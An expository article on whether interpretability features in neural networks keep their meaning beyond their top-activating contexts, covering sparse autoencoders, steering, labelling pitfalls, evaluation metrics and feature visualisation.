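# Whether a learned feature keeps its meaning outside the contexts that activate it

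## What a feature is and what its meaning could be

In research on neural networks, a feature is a direction in a network's internal activity, or a single unit that measures activity along such a direction, that researchers treat as representing something, such as a floppy ear, the city of Paris, or a speaker's disclaimer that it is an AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' internal computations, usually explain networks in terms of features. A researcher typically names a feature after looking at a few inputs that activate it strongly. Other people then use the name more widely, to explain what the network does on inputs nobody has looked at, or to raise an alarm when the feature activates. Experiments can partly settle whether the name still fits in those cases, but the answer also depends on how "meaning" is defined.

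### Neurons and directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model keeps one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and each layer adds to the values in it. A neuron is one of the network's hidden units. Its activation is a single number, large when it responds strongly and often zero otherwise.

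A list of activations is a vector, an arrow in a space with as many axes as the list has entries. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of weights over the entries. How far a vector points along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the vector (3, 2) points 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one entry and 0 in the rest.

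Early researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, with mixed success. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) found many neurons in the image classifier GoogLeNet that seemed to match clear ideas, but also polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap.

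*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that treats positive h as the first feature and negative h as the second is correct whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, h is 0 and the readout detects neither. If each feature is on independently in one input out of a hundred, this failure occurs on average once in ten thousand inputs, and a researcher browsing examples would probably never see it. The failure would be common in a new setting where the two features regularly occur together.

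The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for a neuron, some for a direction, and some for a node in a larger circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a demanding definition, under which a feature's activation must both predict a concept and causally matter to the concept's expression. Under that definition, a direction that activates for dogs but doesn't affect anything the network does with dogs is not a dog feature. In practice, people call something a feature, and often label it, well before anyone has checked both conditions.

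### Sparse autoencoders

Many of the features under discussion come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. With h for the activation vector, its two halves, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set them out, are:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into z, which holds one number per feature. The function σ keeps most of those numbers at zero; a simple choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder multiplies each number in z by that feature's decoder direction, a fixed column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, the reconstruction. In the standard recipe that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared term penalises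 bad reconstruction, the other term penalises total feature activation, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures what a feature stands for or what the network does with it, so researchers have to work those out afterwards.

Take a dictionary of three features for vectors with two entries. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), the encoder uses the same three directions, every encoder bias is −0.1 and the decoder bias is zero. For h = (3, 2) the encoder computes 2.9, 1.9 and −3.7, and ReLU turns the last of these into 0. So z = (2.9, 1.9, 0), and the decoder returns

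2.9 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 1.9),

which misses the original by 0.1 in each entry. A different dictionary that happened to contain a direction pointing along (3, 2) could do the same job with one feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the general point that SAE features are not the only possible decomposition of a network's activity. A good reconstruction therefore leaves open whether the network itself treats this activity as one thing or as two.

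Researchers can test what a feature does by ablating it or steering with it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution while the model runs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as setting zᵢ to 0, which amounts to subtracting zᵢ times the feature's decoder direction from the activations. In the example, ablating the second feature changes (3, 2) to (3, 0.1). Steering either adds the feature's direction to the activations or fixes the feature's value. The additive version changes h to h + c·d, where d is the decoder direction scaled to length 1 and c is the strength. Steering with the example's third feature at c = 4 changes (3, 2) to (−0.2, −0.4).

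Real inputs may never produce a vector like that. If so, the vector is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data used to find, label or test the feature. Inputs can be off-distribution too. For example, computer code is off-distribution for a feature labelled on English web text.

### What activates it, what it changes, what people call it

People use "meaning" for three different facts about a feature. The first is the range of inputs that activate it. The second is its effect on later layers and finally on the logits, the scores a language model gives to each possible next token. The third is its label, a short description written by a person or a language model.

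Liu and Deng treat an SAE feature as a pair of vectors, because an SAE handles a feature's activation and its effect separately. The encoder vector reads from the network's activations, and the decoder vector writes back into them. Either may be interpretable without the other, and the training objective does not require them to be about the same thing.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature whose activating inputs and effects differ but are related. It fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and when active it promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only the activating sentences would have called it a business feature and been surprised by the effect of steering with it. Across the models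 the researchers examined, labels written from activating inputs were better at predicting what turns a feature on, while labels written from the feature's effects were generally better at predicting the text that steering produces. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

What activates a feature can also have little to do with how the feature affects the model's output. Arad and colleagues read a feature's decoder direction directly as a prediction and list the tokens it favours most. Their input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. Their output score is the rise in probability of the listed tokens, weighted by rank, when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt. One feature in an early layer of a Gemma-2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically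 zero. Strongly amplifying it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produces fluent sentences about hair. Features rarely score high on both.

An input score of 0 shows only that the tokens that activate the feature differ from the tokens it promotes. The feature may still have a regular trigger, such as a context in which "hair" is a likely next word. The output score is also limited, because it comes from a single neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and so measures the feature's effect in only one, unusual context.

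Labels can fail even where the evidence for them looks good. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the contexts that activated it most strongly. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With steering at a strength of +500, roughly a third of the typical length of the activation vectors, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at +1000 the disclaimers disappeared entirely. Only a minority of the philosophical samples were fully coherent, so the evidence from Qwen is somewhat unclear. The effect was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting the direction of a comparable feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". The label described the contexts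 in which the feature is naturally active but was a poor predictor of what happens when the feature is strengthened.

A feature's activation and its effect can still agree. Liu and Deng picked out features whose decoder directions point to a tight cluster of related tokens, and ablated 100 of them per layer tested in two models. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature moved the logit of its main token more than removing a comparison feature of matched size did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The decoder directions of these features therefore give some information about their effects. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models met the criterion, whose cut-offs the researchers chose, and each test used the input on which the feature was most active, where a label is most likely to be right.

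Even a correct label omits information about a feature. Olah and colleagues note that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" is correct for all of them but doesn't describe these differences.

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes an internal state represent cats and not, say, cat-shaped things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies that debate to neural networks. It separates the vehicle, which is the internal component, from the content, which is the outside condition the component represents, and notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. The content might depend on how the vehicle relates to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations. The business-and-war feature would be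 about competition under a theory based on inputs, but about war under one based on outputs.

Someone checking a label may find it more useful to ask what the evidence supports. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that a network's activations carry some information about a property. The next three are that a decoder can read the property accurately, that researchers have recovered its actual direction, and that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway. The highest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts what happens in cases that weren't used to build it. Applying a label outside its original contexts requires roughly this last kind of claim, but the usual evidence, a page of strong examples,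 supports only claims near the lowest level.

### The question as Olah and colleagues put it

This mattered in practice for the 2018 article, whose interfaces replaced neuron numbers with pictures. An optimiser generated each picture to activate the neuron strongly, so that a user could see at a glance what the network had detected in a photograph. Near the end, the article asks "do neurons have a relatively consistent meaning across different input images" and whether the generated picture shows that meaning accurately. It acknowledges that its interfaces depend on both answers being yes.

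Their evidence came from several checks on GoogLeNet. They generated pictures without a separate model to make them look realistic, so that everything in a picture was there because it made the neuron fire. They also looked at a range of real images that activated each neuron, and generated deliberately varied pictures to see whether quite different things could activate the same neuron. Many neurons did well on these checks. But GoogLeNet was a favourable case. They chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not yet know why.

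They conceded that polysemantic neurons exist and that adversarial images, which are altered to deceive a network, can fool a feature just as they can a whole classifier. But they argued that features "do not need to be flawless detectors" for it to be useful to think of them as detectors, and that their mistakes can themselves be interesting.

This is a reasonable reply about activation. A neuron that fires for floppy ears, and occasionally for a folded blanket, is still worth calling a floppy-ear detector, at least while the blankets stay rare. The reply is weaker if the errors cluster in settings nobody has checked, because a low error rate on familiar images is then little evidence of a low rate on unfamiliar ones. The reply also doesn't address a feature's effects. All the checks on GoogLeNet's neurons concerned what makes a neuron fire, and the authors treated a neuron's influence on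 the output as a separate problem with its own difficulties. A feature could be a perfect detector and still affect the output differently in different contexts.

### How a fixed direction can have changing effects

A feature's meaning can vary with context even though its decoder direction is the same list of numbers every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that this direction fixes the immediate change to the activations. The layers that follow determine the effects of that change.

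Much of the variation comes from nonlinearity. A standard feed-forward block in a language model computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is again a function such as ReLU. Adding c·d to h shifts the inputs to σ by c·W₁d in every context, but the effect on the output depends on the inputs' values before the shift, which depend on the rest of the context. A unit far below its threshold stays at zero, a unit above it passes on the full shift, and a unit just below it passes on part. Language models also rescale their activations between steps, so an addition of a given size has less effect when the vector it is added to is long.

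Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, can also make a feature's meaning depend on context. The word "bank" may produce a vector that is compatible with both rivers and loans. The network doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity at that position straight away, because a later layer can use "fishing" or "mortgage" elsewhere in the text to resolve it. The same vector can therefore mean different things in two passages. Features can also affect attention itself. Liu and Deng describe features that change which other tokens a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. The effect of such a feature depends on which other tokens are in the text.

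Some features might have a steady role but produce different outputs from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues use a distinction from programming to separate value-like features from pointer-like ones. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as "copy the word that came after this phrase last time", so the word it promotes depends on the prompt. A label could describe such a feature correctly by stating the copying operation, but not by listing the words it promotes.

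When researchers ablate an attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues cite this as a reason to separate causal relevance, whether changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, what the component does. A small effect after ablation may mean that the feature does little, or that other components compensated for its removal.

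An invented network with two units shows how little machinery the problem needs. Let x be the value of a feature that feeds both units:

A = ReLU(x + a − 1)

B = ReLU(x + b − 1)

The numbers a and b come from the context, meaning everything else in the input. Steering raises x, in this case from 0 to 2, and we record the change in each unit.

| Context | a | b | (A, B) at x = 0 | (A, B) at x = 2 | Change |
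|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First real context | 1 | −5 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second real context | −5 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blank context | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In one real context the feature drives A and does not affect B, and in the other it drives B and does not affect A. A researcher who wanted to see the feature by itself might clear the context and switch the feature on, and would find that it drives both units at half strength. This result describes the blank context but neither of the real ones. It looks more trustworthy than it is because it happens to equal the average of the two real effects. Without the ReLUs, the change would be (2, 2) in every row and the choice of context would not matter.

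The blank result also depends on which values of a and b count as blank. With a = b = −1 the same steering changes nothing, and with a = b = 1 the change is (2, 2). The effect also depends on the strength of the steering. Raising x to 1 has no effect in the blank context but changes A by 1 in the first real context. Raising x to 8 in the first real context gives (8, 2), so B turns on, although it stays off in that context at every value of x up to 6.

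## Naming a feature from the inputs that activate it most

To label a feature, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most. They run a large collection of text or images through the network, record how strongly the feature responds to each input, and read the top-ranked ones. Whatever those inputs have in common becomes the label. This method takes little compute and doesn't alter the network, but the label describes only a few inputs from one collection.

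### The procedure

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated this process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran a dataset of ten million tokens through a model in passages of 256 tokens and recorded the activation of every SAE feature. The choice of dataset affected how many features fired at all. In a large dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never fired on this sample, against 1% on text closer to the dictionary's training data.

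For each feature, a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature fired, with the responsible tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. It then wrote a short description of the pattern. The estimated cost of describing a million features was $200.

The last step is to score the label on other excerpts, and researchers commonly use three tests. In simulation, a language model uses only the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the model judges which whole excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label.

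The same label can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline labeled one Gemma feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. It described the right kind of word but was too vague about the sentences in which those words activate the feature.

### Neuron 221

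The best-known warning about top examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ranked sentences from different datasets by how strongly each activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia opened with a date and reported a historical event, and those from a sample of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

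To find out how common this was, they used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 from Quora, 58,645 from the question-answering set, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 from novels. They represented each sentence by the vector of 768 numbers in BERT's last layer at the special token that opens each input. Each of the 768 entries is a neuron. For comparison, they also ranked sentences along random directions in the same space.

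Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating examples or a random sample.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

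Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The samples are small, but the gap between the top examples and the randomly drawn ones is far too large to be due to chance.

The result for random directions is probably more damaging to this naming method than the one for neuron 221. The top ten sentences along a random direction looked as meaningful as those for a real neuron, even though there is no reason to think BERT uses such a direction. Coherent top examples are therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

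Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and similar in content. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along the same direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Annotators also add some error. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another reported 1.6.

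A model's representation space could hold a concept such as mathematics in three ways. If the concept is global, moving in a particular direction from any starting point makes mathematical sentences more frequent. If it is dataset-level, this works only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, mathematical sentences form a cluster, but no direction corresponds to the concept. The ten inputs that activate a feature most can look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept justifies applying the label to arbitrary text.

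Global directions seem to exist in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets. That is still far more than expected by chance, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one dataset held in all four.

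Unlike BERT's neurons, SAE features are inactive on most inputs. This ought to help, because a labeller can ask when a feature fires at all, instead of only which inputs activate it most. Paulo and colleagues found that an SAE with random weights, attached to a trained model, had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. Their scoring step would therefore have rejected most labels for random directions.

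In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, especially in larger models, the feature labels scored about as well as those for SAEs on trained models. The test does not give high scores to everything, because scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector. The features from random networks responded mostly to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike features from trained networks, did not become more abstract in later layers. A feature can therefore score well because it has a regular trigger in text, even if the network has learned nothing about that trigger.

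### What the top of the list leaves out

Even within a single dataset, the top examples omit inputs that activate the feature weakly and inputs that don't activate it, and these two omissions cause opposite errors.

Labels written only from a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The label written from those examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A label written from examples across the whole activation range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 and 0.93. The feature apparently responded partly to spelling, which was not evident from the strongest examples alone.

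Sampling more widely doesn't always improve the label. Another feature's top examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, the labelling model produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. One reason to care most about strong activations is that a weakly active SAE feature contributes little to the reconstruction. But most of the activations covered by an explanation or an alarm that counts every non-zero activation will be weaker ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) suggests that the difference between strong and weak activations matters more for some features than for others. The most interpretable features stayed predictable from their strongest to their weakest examples, while predictions for the rest became much less accurate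 as activations weakened.

Labels based only on inputs that activate a feature tend to be too broad. Each top example has many properties, and when several properties always appear together, the examples can't show which one activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled "third-person singular verbs", but which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fitted the titles because they all contained such a verb, but new texts written to match the label did not activate the feature. Image labels have the same weakness when the objects in the top photographs share a background.

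### Scoring a label on strong activations only

The scoring step meant to catch these mistakes often repeats the bias of the labelling step. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) analyses 18 metrics for scoring labels, treating a label as a prediction of when a unit will fire. Recall is then the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. A common evaluation, which asks people whether the label fits the inputs that activate the unit most, measures only recall.

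*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" earned a high score. To see how that can happen, suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences contain "stop" and the feature fires on ten of them, six with "don't stop" and four with "can't stop". The last column of the table gives intersection over union, which is the number of sentences that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either.

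| Label | Sentences that fit | Of these, activating | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "don't stop" | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first and last labels have the same recall, even though four out of five sentences containing "stop" don't activate the feature. Adding random negative examples hardly helps. Only 40 of the 990 sentences that don't activate the feature contain "stop", so a random draw of ten will include 0.4 of them on average. In a test with the ten activating sentences and ten random non-activating ones, the label "stop" would be right about 98% of the time.

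Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics for this problem by damaging correct labels. One test removed half of the places where the concept was marked as present, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other marked the concept as present in an equal number of extra inputs, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric's score should drop in both cases, and to pass, a metric had to drop for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

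Recall never dropped when the label became too broad. Correlation dropped for 99.9% of real neurons when computed over a uniform sample of inputs, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations and half was random. Researchers often use that mixed sample for simulation scores because it needs fewer examples. The failures were worst for units that rarely fire, which SAE training is designed to produce.

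Low precision also occurs among SAE features with high interpretability scores. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating excerpts for each feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. They didn't give it the feature's written label, so a badly worded label could not explain why a text failed to activate the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Human judges who didn't know which texts had activated the feature rated 79% of those that hadn't as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% of those that had. About 6% of these features therefore miss many inputs that a reader would expect to activate them. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had already excluded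 rare features and features that stopped firing with less surrounding text.

Testing a label across all inputs is expensive when people do the judging. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated a cost of about $600 for one neuron and one label with three raters per image. They chose images on which the neuron was strongly active and a model gave the concept a high probability of being present, then weighted the answers to correct for the bias in that choice. This took about a thirtieth as many images for the same accuracy. The raters' answers were wrong 13% of the time, and a better way of combining them cut the cost by another factor of five. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to look only at top examples than it was, at least for image models.

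### The coffee feature and the coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) shows how these problems appear to someone using ready-made labels. The researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 Sonnet results in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written from activating text.

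Much of the original work replicated. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose across four groups of sentences that ranged from unrelated to plainly about coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was amplified. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also fired and steered the model as their labels suggested.

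Other labels failed in simple tests. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled with the word Morocco and related concepts also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and amplifying it in a text about daily routine made the model repeat "morning". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on the exposure of a photograph.

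In these three cases activation and steering agree, and only the label is wrong. The features follow a string of letters or a word, while the labelling model described a topic. One would expect this if the examples it saw mentioned coffee often and coffins rarely, though Ronge and colleagues did not examine those examples. Testing the features on a short list of words that share the spelling but not the meaning would have exposed all three errors.

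Some labels were also misleading about how much context a feature needs. A layer 18 feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself but did activate on "cup of poison". Another feature, whose label mentioned climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Readers could not have learned this from its top examples, because a ranked list shows which inputs activate a feature most, not how many others do.

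Differences between similar labels did not reliably match differences in what activated the features either. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Latte art" for the one about cafés and coffee culture, and compared the activations. With few exceptions, the features did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them.

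Their tennis example is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite sport is" by writing about baseball. When they amplified the only tennis feature in layer 16 at a strength of 1, the model wrote about soccer, then basketball, and never mentioned tennis. At a strength of 2, it wrote about tennis, Serena Williams and Roger Federer. Ronge and colleagues leave the cause open.

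The soccer answer may not mean that the feature has anything to do with soccer. The paper reports only one continuation for each strength, generated with some randomness in word choice. The lower strength could have raised the logit of "tennis" without making it the highest, and also moved "soccer" ahead of "baseball" if those two were already close. Checking the logits would have shown whether this happened. In any case, someone who had tried only the lower strength would have rejected a label that the higher strength supports.

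Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and reported selected cases, so their results can't be used to estimate what proportion of labels are wrong. The results do show that errors are easy to find in a public set of labels, and that readers can't tell from a label's wording whether it is correct.

### Collecting better examples

A labeller can remove much of this error before doing any experiment on the network by testing the feature on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. The hardest part is interpreting results that differ between datasets. A feature that fires on web text but never on computer code may be specialised, in which case the label should include the specialisation.

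In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for the same features on four text collections, including two of general web text, the Pile and C4. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. Drawing different examples from the same collection could also reshuffle the ranking, though average scores moved little. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, on a scale where values below 0.5 count as poor. Across collections, this value didn't exceed 0.42 for any scoring method in either of their two models. One score from one draw is therefore a weak reason for trusting one feature over another, and repeating the draw is an easy check. The result doesn't show that each score is mostly noise, because the value can also be low when features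 differ little to begin with.

A feature's label sometimes still fits when the dataset changes. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a Llama 3.1 feature linked to hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). The feature's top examples in a second, more general dataset fitted the original description. GPT-5, given only that description, then predicted the feature's activation on 24 new cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real values. Sixteen of the cases were spread across the activation range, but the other eight came from the very top, which probably made the task easier.

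Recent practice is to combine the two kinds of sample that Paulo and colleagues compared, top examples and examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. The strong examples make a pattern easy to see, and the weaker ones can show that that pattern is too narrow. The scoring examples come from separate articles, and two language models each test the labels that the other wrote.

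The remaining choice is which negative examples to use. A near-miss negative fits the label, or nearly fits it, but does not activate the feature. In the invented "stop" example, replacing the ten random negatives with ten sentences that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature would cut the broad label's accuracy from about 98% to 50%, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such cases automatically by looking for features with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this, scoring each label on up to 50 inputs where a similar feature fires and the labelled one does not. This method works only if the dictionary contains a suitable neighbour. A coffee feature's nearest neighbours may all concern drinks, in which case the coffins will be included only if the labeller thinks of them.

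## Generating an input that maximises a feature

Top-activating examples can only come from inputs that already exist. Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, constructs a new input instead. An optimiser starts from noise and changes it step by step to make the chosen feature respond more strongly, and the labeller then looks at the result. The method began with images, and most of the evidence about its reliability comes from image classifiers.

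### The algorithm

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated the task as finding

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here x is an image written as a vector of pixel values, h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ is the fixed norm of x. Without a fixed norm, the optimiser could often raise the activation simply by increasing the image's contrast.

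A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the input of length ρ that activates it most is its weight vector scaled to that length. With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1, this input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. The input (0, 1) has the same length but gives only 4.

Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They kept the network's weights fixed and started from an image whose pixels had random values between 0 and 1. They computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation. They then moved the image a short step along the gradient, rescaled it to the average length of images in the dataset, and repeated these steps until the activation hardly rose any more.

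Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the activation even though a better input exists elsewhere. To see how often this happened, Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The pattern found for one unit also activated few other units. In these networks, at least, it made sense to speak of the input that activates a unit most.

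### Keeping the image legible

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the approach to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. In large classifiers, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, high-contrast noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. Much of the later work therefore focused on regularisers, which are penalties or extra steps that push the optimiser towards more natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several that made the results more recognisable.

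Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compared the main approaches on GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). They usually maximised a channel, a set of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. They linked the noise in the resulting images to adversarial images and traced part of it to the network's architecture. Some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring values, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and gradient ascent adds these to the image at every step.

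One way to reduce noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image after each step, but this also removes genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the feature after small changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert usually ran 2,560 steps, at each one shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. They also had the optimiser adjust the strengths of wave patterns of different widths instead of individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

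The most realistic images come from a learned prior. A second model, trained on real images, generates the candidates, and the optimiser searches only among its outputs. However, this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

Stronger regularisation makes images easier to read but brings back the correlations of real photographs, which generating an image was mainly meant to avoid. Optimising for activation alone favours grass behind a dog only if the grass raises the activation, but a strong prior trained on dog photographs might add it anyway.

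### Generating several different images

A single image may show only one of the things that activate a feature. *Feature Visualization* addresses this with a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. For each image, the method computes a table G for one layer, called a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (response of channel i × response of channel j),

where the sum runs over all positions in the image. The table records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The diversity term is then

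C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b),

summed over all pairs of different images a and b. The cosine is close to 1 when two tables have similar proportions, so C is higher when the images differ in style. The optimiser maximises C together with the activation.

For one neuron, a single generated image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A set of images generated to be diverse included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) similarly searched for images that differ from one another as much as possible while still activating a unit, to find out which changes the unit ignores.

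The diversity term, which rewards differences between the images in a batch, can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, so a detail that appears in only one image may have nothing to do with the feature.

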